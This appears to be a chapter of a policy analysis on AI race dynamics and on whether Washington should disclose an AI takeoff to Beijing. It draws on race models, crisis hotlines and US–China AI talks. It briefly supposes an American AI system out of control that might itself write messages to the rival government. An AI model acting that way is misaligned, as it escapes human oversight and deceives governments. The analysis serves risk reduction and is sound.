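The Cuban case suggests that a rival may act dangerously when it learns that its weakness is known. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked more generally whether a race to build the first powerful AI becomes more dangerous when the competitors know where they stand.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability usually decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can overtake most rivals by dropping its precautions.

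A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then solve for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety, under different assumptions about what the teams know. With n teams the answers are:

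- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team chooses s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.
- **Public information.** Everyone knows everything. The leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

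In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If they know nothing, each has an even chance of winning. A team that gave up one percentage point of safety would raise its chance of winning by half a point, but add one point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it wins. These effects cancel out, so neither team gives up any safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

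If each team knows its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number. Weak teams take more risks because they suffer the consequences of their recklessness only if they win, which they rarely do. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, so if it wins, the chance of disaster is 25%, regardless of its rival's capability.

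If both capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on the gap between them. The laggard hates losing enough to drop every precaution for a chance to win. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its own safety until its score matches that of a laggard with no safety at all. A leader with a capability of 1.5 can keep a safety level of only 0.1 against a rival at 1.4, but it can be completely safe against a rival at 0.4.

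| Capabilities of leader and laggard | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 25% | 0% |
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

In this example, public knowledge makes the race safer whenever the laggard has less than half the leader's capability, which happens half the time. It still raises the average risk, because risk cannot fall below zero, however large the lead. The information therefore reduces risk in lopsided races by less than it increases risk in close ones.

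The risk also depends on enmity and the number of teams. Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers the two averages to 19% and 23%. With five teams instead of two and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 60% even under complete ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues find that public information can be safer than private information when both enmity and µ are low, so they do not recommend secrecy in general. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

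### When the best team does not always win

In that model the higher score always wins, even by a hair, which gives a team a strong reason to shave off a little more safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption. They keep two states, random capabilities, the choice of safety and enmity, but a better score only improves a state's odds. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

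exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how much a lead decides who wins the race. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and more than 99% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

More decisive races are generally more dangerous. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether public information helps. In a run with high enmity (0.9) and a µ of 1.44, public information was riskier than private information when m was above about 6, and safer when it was below. If a tiny advantage will settle the race, two rivals who know they are close have a strong incentive to cut corners. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains them little, and both become more careful. Under private information, much of the danger comes from weak competitors who take risks without knowing how far behind they are.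 Telling them can persuade them to stop.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race before Gilpatric's speech as an example of this. Khrushchev hoped his boasts would convince the Americans that they could not catch up. He gave no proof, and the Americans, believing they were behind, built faster. They tested their first ICBM in 1958 and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that there might have been no dangerous race if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. Their example of the opposite effect is Sputnik, which showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

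The missile example has a weakness, which is that Washington went on building after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead. Gilpatric recalled in 1986 that the Air Force had first wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles and then 2,000, and that McNamara settled on 1,000. The Air Force was competing with the Navy's Polaris submarines as well as with the Soviet Union, so news of Soviet weakness did little to reduce the number of missiles it wanted. News that China is behind might do just as little to slow companies that compete with one another at home. Building more missiles also differs from building them carelessly, and the model includes only carelessness.

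### How well the models fit a takeoff

A takeoff closely resembles this in some ways. Only a few developers are near the front. The first to finish could gain a very large advantage, which counts as high enmity in the models because losing would hurt even a country that bore its rival no ill will. Safety testing takes time, and a disaster could harm everyone.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. They also study a variation in which the loser's carelessness adds to the risk, which fits AI particularly well because the loser of a real race also runs dangerous tests. The risk is higher in this version because each state suffers less of the harm from its own shortcuts and expects less benefit from its own caution.

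Other assumptions do not fit the US-China case. In both models, competitors cannot attack each other, so a laggard with no hope of winning loses, whereas a real government in that position might consider a preventive attack. Competitors also cannot negotiate or spy, although theft and copying are among the main ways a laggard closes the gap in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues list spying, voluntary disclosure and agreements as subjects for later work.

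*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have an interest in keeping such a bargain. When the prize for coming first is large, however, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

Both race models also fix capability at the start, whereas in a takeoff the leader's capability climbs quickly. And when information is public in the models, each side learns both sides' capabilities. If Washington warned Beijing, Beijing would learn how far ahead the Americans were, but Washington would learn nothing new about China. The American developer would still have to guess how much safety it could keep without losing the race, while its Chinese rival would know how much it had to give up to compete.

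The models are therefore useful for identifying which facts matter, above all the size of the gap and the value of a small gain, but their percentages are not forecasts.

### The argument that disclosure would cause a panicked race

The most common objection to warning a rival is that the rival would panic, drop its safeguards and try to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk to the player that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The researchers conclude that fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early momentum can produce unsafe play, and that a taste for risk does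 not fully explain it. In the experiment, though, unsafe play endangered only the player who chose it, whereas a government also has to consider a disaster that would hit its own country even if its rival caused it.

One reply is that ignorance causes panic too. Americans in the late 1950s raced because they thought they were losing, and an accurate Soviet statement would have calmed them. A Chinese government that heard rumours of a takeoff might imagine something worse than the truth. But this reply works only if the truth is less alarming than the rumour, and in a real takeoff it may not be.

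Another reply is that the leader's conduct matters more than its message. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too, and it disputes the common view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. If that is right, a leader that kept quiet and ran its takeoff at full speed would set off the race anyway once the signs became visible, while one that disclosed the takeoff and slowed down might avoid it.

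Evidence of the leader's restraint could then be as important as evidence of its capability. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that each choose when to stop developing a technology that could ruin them all. Each firm wants everyone to stop, but dislikes going first if its rival will find out only after a delay. When the delay is long enough, they can go on racing forever. A warning would deal with that problem if it came with quick, checkable evidence that the leader had paused, but not if it consisted only of impressive test results.

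These replies show that how far the objection applies depends on the rival's circumstances and on what else is in the message, but they do not refute it.

### When a warning would speed up the rival

A warning is most likely to speed up a rival that is close behind, has resources in reserve and believes that a small improvement could decide the race. It would learn from the warning that it might gain by dropping its precautions. A rival that had not taken the technology seriously would have the most room to accelerate, as the Soviet Union had in 1945, when its atomic programme was small. If Chinese leaders are still sceptical of superintelligence when the warning comes, they could respond by giving one developer the chips, money and engineers now spread across many.

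The risk of telling a rival that it is behind depends on the timing. Long before a takeoff, nobody can be sure which approach will work, so the race is not very decisive and sharing information is fairly safe. Deep into a takeoff, the gap may be too wide for the rival to close by being reckless. The early weeks of a takeoff look most dangerous, because the rival is still only months behind and can see that catching up will get harder the longer it waits. The models cannot be used to confirm this because they assume fixed capabilities, but it is a reason not to delay a warning until the evidence is certain, if that certainty will come only after the takeoff has begun.

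Telling a rival that it is behind can't speed it up if it is already going as fast as it can. The Soviet missile programme was close to that point in October 1961, so Gilpatric's speech could not have made the new Soviet missile ready much sooner. According to the September estimate, the Soviets could add a few ICBMs in an emergency in early 1962, but only by deploying a new model before they had tested it thoroughly, and they could not have relied on it. They were already hurrying. A year before the speech, a prototype of that new generation of missiles had exploded on the launch pad and killed dozens of people, including the commander of the Soviet rocket forces.

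China could be in a similar position if its developers were already using every available chip and had cut safety testing to the minimum. A warning would then do little to speed up the race, but it could still do harm. Khrushchev could not build ICBMs any faster, so he moved the missiles he had within range of the United States. A Chinese government that could not train better models in time would also look for a substitute, such as stealing the American model's weights or sabotaging the project. It would have more reason to negotiate than a rival that still hoped to win, but only if the warning came with something to negotiate about.

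## Crisis lines from 1963 to 2023: when they worked and when nobody answered

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained through letters that could take half a day to arrive. The next year their governments set up a crisis line, a standing, direct link for urgent messages. The United States has had similar links to China since 1998, but Chinese officials have often declined to answer when American officials most wanted to talk. A warning about a takeoff would have to travel over a link like these, and it would do little good if nobody answered or if it reached the wrong official and went no further.

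### Letters during the Cuban missile crisis

On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev offered Kennedy a way out of the Cuban missile crisis, writing that if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, the Soviet military specialists there would no longer be needed. The *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) records that a messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Embassy staff then had to translate it and cable it to Washington. According to the reprint *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), it went to the White House at 9:15 that evening, eleven and a half hours after it was delivered to the embassy.

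Before Kennedy answered, Khrushchev broadcast a tougher offer, which also required the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess why the terms had changed.

The Soviet embassy in Washington was no faster. It gave its cables to a messenger from Western Union, a commercial telegraph company. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) quotes Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the messenger would "not stop to chat on the way with some girl".

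By the end both leaders were negotiating in public because it was quicker. Khrushchev announced on the radio on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy wrote in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that he was answering the broadcast at once, although the official text had not reached him. But a broadcast also commits a leader in front of allies and opponents, which had been part of the trouble with Gilpatric's speech a year earlier.

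### The line of 1963

In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested to American officials that Washington and Moscow set up a direct link, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Talks on it stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis showed why it was needed. In December 1962 the United States proposed a link for emergencies that moved too fast for normal diplomacy. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the Americans saw no need to list in advance every situation in which a leader might use it.

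The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (FAS, 1963) required each government to keep its end working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side relied on its own translators. If the telegraph cable failed, operators could switch to a radio circuit.

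The line carried text rather than voice. Simon and Simon explain that officials thought a telephone might make war more likely, because a leader could lose his temper, phrase something badly, decide too quickly or be mistranslated. A written message gave him time to consider his answer.

The agreement also dealt with forgery and eavesdropping. Each government prepared the key tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them through the embassies, so a message that decoded properly had almost certainly come from the other government. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) describes how a stamp printed across the side of each paper key roll would reveal copying. Anyone who unrolled the paper to copy it could not rewind it at exactly the same tension, so the stamp would look distorted. Operators at both ends test the line every hour, according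 to the U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*.

### How Johnson and Kosygin used it in June 1967

The line carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, a few hours after Israel attacked Egypt. Washington received the message from Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at 7:59 a.m., according to the *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Notations on the *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) show that Moscow received Johnson's answer an hour later.

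Leaders spent most of the time between hotline messages thinking about their replies. The Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times for an exchange on the evening of 6 June. Moscow began sending at 6:07, and Johnson had a rough translation at 6:15. He then met his advisers, approved a reply at 7:45, and had it in Moscow at 8:28. The equipment accounted for a few minutes of the delay. The rest was time for reflection, which the use of text was meant to allow.

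The exchange of 8 June came closest to a disclosure. Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean, and American carriers launched aircraft. The Soviet navy might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened before Kosygin heard it from anyone else. Simon and Simon report that this impressed the Soviet leaders, and that Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson so. The message worked partly because it was easy to believe. Soviet ships nearby could see what the aircraft did, and nothing in the message implied that the United States would be stronger the following year.

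Two days later, as Israel advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take all necessary steps, "including military", unless the fighting stopped. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no counter-threat and assured Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and would not occupy Damascus. The crisis passed, though Simon and Simon credit the Americans' restraint more than the line.

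They also think that the Soviet leaders never treated the line as anything special. Neither side used it from 12 May to 4 June, while the region drifted towards war. Kosygin's first message was vague and not urgent, and they suspect that the Soviet leadership drafted it before the war to gain time for its Arab allies. A secure line plainly does not guarantee that its users are sincere, but the evidence for this particular suspicion is circumstantial. For example, the message mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours.

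Simon and Simon's main conclusion is that the line was a poor place to negotiate because it was faster than everything that would normally inform a decision. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to find out over lunch how the Americans would react if Moscow intervened, but the leaders had settled the matter by the time he had lunch. If Washington disclosed a takeoff and proposed limits at the same time, it could send the offer over a crisis line, but officials and technical experts would have to work out the terms through a slower channel.

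### Duties to notify

The agreement of 1963 gave each government a way to send a message and left it free to send nothing. A second agreement, signed on 30 September 1971, added notification duties, which oblige a government to tell the other side about defined kinds of event. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the full text. Each side had to notify the other:

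- immediately, of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war;
- immediately, if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if it saw signs of interference with those systems or their communications, where this could lead to war;
- in advance, of any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

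For other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side could choose whether to inform the other or ask it for information. The two sides would send urgent messages of all these kinds mainly over the hotline.

A duty of this kind makes a message easier to send and to interpret. Officials do not have to argue during a crisis about whether notifying the rival would look weak, and the rival can treat the notice as ordinary compliance. If no notice comes, the rival can point to a definite breach. Ruhl suggests a similar agreement for AI incidents, and it could also require notice of large training runs.

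But the duties of 1971 depended on events that both governments could recognise, such as a launch or an object on a radar screen. A takeoff may involve no such event. Even METR and Anthropic differed over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under a duty to report "a takeoff", a reluctant government could easily decide that one had not yet started. A duty tied to something countable, such as the start of a training run above an agreed size, would be harder to evade but would miss an acceleration that used no extra computing power.

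The superpowers made their launch notices more precise in 1988. The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (U.S. Department of State) required at least 24 hours' warning before the launch of any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice had to give the planned date, launch area and impact area, and stayed valid for four days if the launch was delayed.

By then Washington and Moscow had separate offices for such notices. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* dates from September 1987, and the two centres opened the following April. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the defence ministry. They have their own satellite link, and their staff meet at least once a year. The governments agreed on the types and format of the messages and can add new types. The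 centres have no role in managing a crisis, and the hotline is still for heads of government.

The agreement also lets either side send messages outside the agreed list as a sign of goodwill, and keeps them confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. A similar clause would help with a development that nobody had thought to define. A government could raise it quietly, through an office used to receiving messages, without first calling it an emergency.

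### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a large rocket rise from the Norwegian coast. It was a Black Brant XII carrying instruments to study the northern lights. According to the Nuclear Museum, it was about the size of an American Trident II, a submarine-launched nuclear missile. The alert went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin, and an officer brought him the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. The US European Command says he reportedly had ten minutes to decide. Russian observers soon saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia. The command adds that accounts differ widely on how close Yeltsin came to ordering an attack.

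Norway had given notice five weeks earlier. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo, naming the type of rocket, a launch period from 15 January to 10 February, and the areas where each stage would fall. It asked the embassies to inform their governments and said no reply was necessary.

The Nuclear Museum thinks the letter never reached officials in Russia, probably because of a bureaucratic error. Or it may have arrived and nobody saw why it mattered. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, and the letter named a four-stage rocket but did not mention that it was far larger than the others. Either way, the radar crews did not know the launch was coming. If the Russian early-warning service had been required to acknowledge the letter, the lack of a reply would have revealed the problem weeks in advance.

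Washington could make the same mistake with a takeoff. A note to the Chinese foreign ministry might take days to reach the intelligence and military staff who watch American AI companies and would raise the alarm. If they saw signs of a takeoff first, they might report that the Americans had hidden it. The note would also have to state plainly what was new. Otherwise, a diplomat who had read many announcements of faster AI progress might file it with the rest, as someone may have done with the letter about the 608th rocket.

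### American calls to Beijing

China and the United States agreed on a line between their leaders in 1998, after a crisis over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023) reports that President Clinton used it that year to ask Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. The two countries also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998, under which their officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and a line for incidents in space in 2015.

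Chinese officials did not take American calls after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island of Hainan, where China held them for eleven days. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* quotes an expert who says that President Bush tried twelve times to reach Jiang and failed.

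The defence link of 2008 was meant to work better. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023) explains that one side requests a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to reply, although the officials may talk sooner. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy. The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later.

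The best-known calls that went through were from General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. In October 2020, just before the American presidential election, US officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. Ruhl writes that Milley reportedly used the defence link to reassure Li, and allegedly told him, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." The quotation comes from a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. Milley called again in January 2021, after Trump supporters stormed the Capitol, to say that the American government was stable and would not attack. According to Chen, the two men talked for more than an hour.

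It is hard to know how much these calls achieved. China might have done nothing anyway, and a general cannot guarantee that his president will let him warn an enemy. Milley later told the Senate that the defence secretary's staff had coordinated the calls, but some politicians accused him of acting behind Trump's back. If Li had heard that accusation during the call, he would have had to wonder whom Milley spoke for. China's fear was also relatively easy to calm, because it was of a preemptive attack within days, and each day without one was evidence that Milley was telling the truth.

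In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Chinese officers again refused American calls. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US government said it was a spying device, and the Chinese government said it was a weather balloon. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked for a call within hours, but Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister, declined. Five days later, the Chinese defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Senior military contacts resumed only in December 2023, a month after Biden and Xi met in California.

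### Why Beijing has not answered

The simplest explanation is that nobody at the Chinese end has permission to talk. Chen points out that power in Beijing is centralised and officials have little freedom to deal with the Americans on their own. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 link for the Pentagon, found that Chinese staff would answer test calls and accept holiday greetings. But when an American raised anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and call back, and then nothing happened.

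This would explain late answers, such as the one in 2009, better than outright refusals. The Soviet leadership also made decisions collectively, yet it exchanged messages rapidly on 10 June 1967. The Politburo, its highest decision-making body, was meeting throughout the war and wanted to talk. Text probably helped too, because a committee can read a message together and agree on an answer, whereas a general on the telephone must respond alone to questions his superiors have not seen. The links the Americans have tried to use with Beijing were built for calls, which may suit American habits better than Chinese ones.

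Another explanation is that Beijing regards a crisis line as a licence for risky behaviour. According to Fortune, Chinese leaders suspect that the Americans want to provoke China and then talk their way out of the consequences. Chen adds that discussing the safety of American patrols near China might look like accepting the patrols. Chinese officials have said much the same in public. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei as defence minister, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

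The Chinese position is more reasonable than it sounds in American accounts. The 2001 collision involved an American plane near the Chinese coast. In 2023, if one accepts that the balloon was civilian, the Pentagon destroyed it first and offered to explain afterwards, which is not much of a consultation. An analyst quoted by GZERO Media attributes the refusals to a belief that dialogue is incompatible with deterrence: an opponent who cannot be sure of calming things down will be more careful. But American behaviour changed little. Surveillance flights near China resumed the month after the collision, despite Bush's twelve failed calls.

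Beijing also withholds contact as a political signal. Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes a history of Chinese officials suspending military channels during disputes. Chinese delegates skipped the 2020 maritime talks over a disagreement about the agenda, and Beijing cancelled the 2022 talks in protest at Pelosi's visit. Chen cites a 2020 Chinese military textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*, which advises using an unavoidable crisis for political ends. Ely Ratner, an American defence official, complained to the Senate in 2023 that Beijing opened and closed channels to show pleasure or displeasure.

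Most of this evidence comes from Americans, who had reason to publicise the calls that failed, and successful calls tend to stay secret. Still, in the known cases, Chinese officials refused to talk when they were angry about something the Americans had done, but talked to Milley when they were frightened and wanted to know what the Americans were about to do.

China's mood when warned about a takeoff would probably depend on whether it heard the news from Washington first. If the Chinese government had heard only rumours, it would want information, as it did in October 2020. But a government that had already discovered a hidden takeoff would have a grievance and might see a late call as another attempt to avoid the consequences of a provocation, which is another reason to call early.

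### Notices that China has sent

China has a better record of giving notice before planned tests. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental ballistic missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean in more than four decades. The Chinese defence ministry said it had informed the countries concerned beforehand. The Pentagon confirmed receiving some advance notice and called this a step in the right direction, although Japan's government said it had received none. China had no agreement with the United States that required notice, though it has had one with Russia since 2009.

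The notice was easier to give before a planned test than it would have been in a crisis. China chose the time, its leaders could approve the text in advance, and no one had just been humiliated. Silence would also have been dangerous for China, since American warning systems would detect the missile. The notice shows that Chinese leaders are willing to tell the United States about a military activity when they can prepare the message and see a benefit in sending it, but it does not show that they would answer an unexpected call.

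Some Chinese officers favour more of this. Ruhl mentions Zhou Bo, a senior colonel who has cited the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model for managing competition between Washington and Beijing. The agreement set out how naval commanders should behave and what they should signal when they met, so they did not have to improvise a conversation.

### What a usable line needs

The recipient of a warning needs the authority to act on it. The 1963 agreement required prompt delivery to the head of government, whereas Norway relied on embassies to pass on its letter, and Sedney's Chinese contacts could answer the telephone but not discuss anything. A message about an AI takeoff should go to an office that can reach Xi within hours and judge a technical claim. That office should have to acknowledge each message and confirm that the relevant intelligence and military staff have seen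 it. The sender also needs clear authority, which some doubted Milley had.

People disagree about how often officials should use such a line. Chen wants to keep the US–China hotlines for real emergencies, so that Beijing comes to see a call as a last resort and not as an excuse. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, emphasize regular contact instead. They conclude from the maritime agreement that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical out of it. But regular meetings did not protect the maritime talks in 2020 or 2022, and years of successful test calls did not get crisis calls answered. Officials need to practise getting a decision. A monthly exchange of short written answers, each approved by that side's leaders, would show much more than a test call does about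 how long Beijing takes to decide.

The Cold War arrangement met both concerns by splitting the work. The risk reduction centres handled frequent, routine notices, and the leaders' line stayed free for emergencies. Washington could send early signs of a takeoff through a similar office, before it was sure of them, and save the leaders' line for when it had something urgent to say or propose.

Agreed message types would help with the two obstacles that recur in the Chinese record, approval and suspicion. If the leadership in Beijing has already approved a form for a type of notice, its staff can accept such a notice without asking whether doing so concedes anything. A form also requires the sender to be specific. A launch notice must give the launch's time, origin and destination. A notice of an AI takeoff might state what has changed, how confident the government is, what it has done in response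 and when it will write again.

The recipient must also be able to tell that a message is genuine. This was a problem for specialists in 1963, but AI systems can now imitate a known person's voice and face well enough that a video call is weak proof of who is speaking. Text protected by keys that the governments have exchanged by hand is much harder to fake. This old-fashioned method would be especially valuable if the message said that an American AI system was out of control, because the Chinese recipient would have to consider whether that system had written it.

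Finally, the line has to survive an attack. The original line had a backup radio circuit in case the cable failed, and a 1971 agreement added two satellite systems, one supplied by each side, with several terminals in each country. Separate routes matter more if attackers can use AI to search many systems for weaknesses at once. Attackers could stop a message getting through without breaking the encryption, by cutting the power at a terminal or disabling the ordinary office networks that a duty officer uses to reach a minister at night.

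Blocking a US–China line would be especially dangerous because Washington is used to silence from Beijing. If an American warning never arrived, officials in Washington would probably assume that China was refusing to talk. Hourly automatic tests would let them distinguish a blocked line from a refusal, as long as the tests ran over the same equipment as real messages. The 1971 agreement required each side to report interference with its missile-warning systems and their communications, and a similar duty could cover the crisis line itself. Both governments would also have to order their own hackers not to interfere with it. They might well do so, since a government that is secretly attacking its rival's data centres needs a way to stop the fighting from spreading as much as its victim does.

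## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear decisions

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the two countries' first such statement. If the United States disclosed a takeoff to China, it could repeat the statement to calm any fear that it had given a new AI system the power to launch missiles. But China might more realistically fear that AI would help the United States destroy or disable Chinese nuclear forces while American officials still made every decision.

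### From Woodside to Geneva

The two leaders first agreed to hold talks on AI a year earlier, on 15 November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced them without mentioning risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that in private, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency link for AI.

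About nine American and nine Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (The Japan Times, 2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also lists officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. His delegation included officials from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and from the agencies for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

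Accounts differ on whether nuclear weapons came up. The Japan Times reported that both sides stressed that they wanted to avoid a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the talks were believed not to have covered nuclear decisions. Both could be right if the delegates voiced this concern but did not discuss who would authorise a launch. A week after the meeting, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later talks.

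The talks disappointed the Americans, even though the governments had set low expectations. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking machines. In the interview *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (WVIA, 2026), Center said the Chinese were professional and courteous but "chose not to take the AI risk seriously". He thought they were seeking geopolitical advantage.

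Beijing's choice of delegation leader may partly explain this. Yang was a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States, and his job included protesting against American restrictions. The Americans also had a complaint, about Chinese misuse of AI. According to AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024), the two governments' summaries, published the next day, hinted at the tension between them.

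### Did Beijing find loss of control too abstract?

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered two explanations to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026. First, he said, Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match the full range of human abilities. China was concentrating on using AI in its industries, so its officials regarded misalignment and loss of control as "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to them. Second, they naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Sullivan believed Xi and Wang accepted the need for cooperation in principle but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

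The two explanations have different implications for how a government should disclose a takeoff. If Chinese officials merely found the danger abstract, test results from a real system could change their minds. But if they suspected a trap, impressive results accompanied by a proposal for joint limits could make them more suspicious, because the results would show how much the country proposing the limits stood to gain from freezing the race.

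Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested as they claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that many were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic unveiled in spring 2026. He believes China was not behind by choice. The newspaper also reports that Beijing has a history of claiming to be behind to win concessions.

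The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the Geneva meeting, which Geopolitechs translated, describes a professional and constructive exchange about AI risks and governance. China wanted the United Nations to lead, and it protested against American restrictions. The summary does not mention loss of control, which is consistent with Sullivan's account. But it treats the restrictions as part of the meeting's subject, whereas the Americans saw them as a diversion.

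In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue, the Chinese scholar Xiao Qian writes that China sees the export controls as an attempt to contain its AI development and preserve American dominance. The resulting mistrust, Xiao writes, has left little room for talks on AI governance. Xiao still considers the larger dangers concrete and wants the two countries to discuss how to prevent existential risks and maintain human control.

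Other Chinese experts seem to agree. In April 2026 an American group spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing asking about loss of control, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that people there shared the group's concern. The group favours engagement with China, so it may have met the people most likely to agree with it. But Center also told WVIA in September that more Chinese researchers now took the risks seriously and that China's leaders spoke about them a little more openly.

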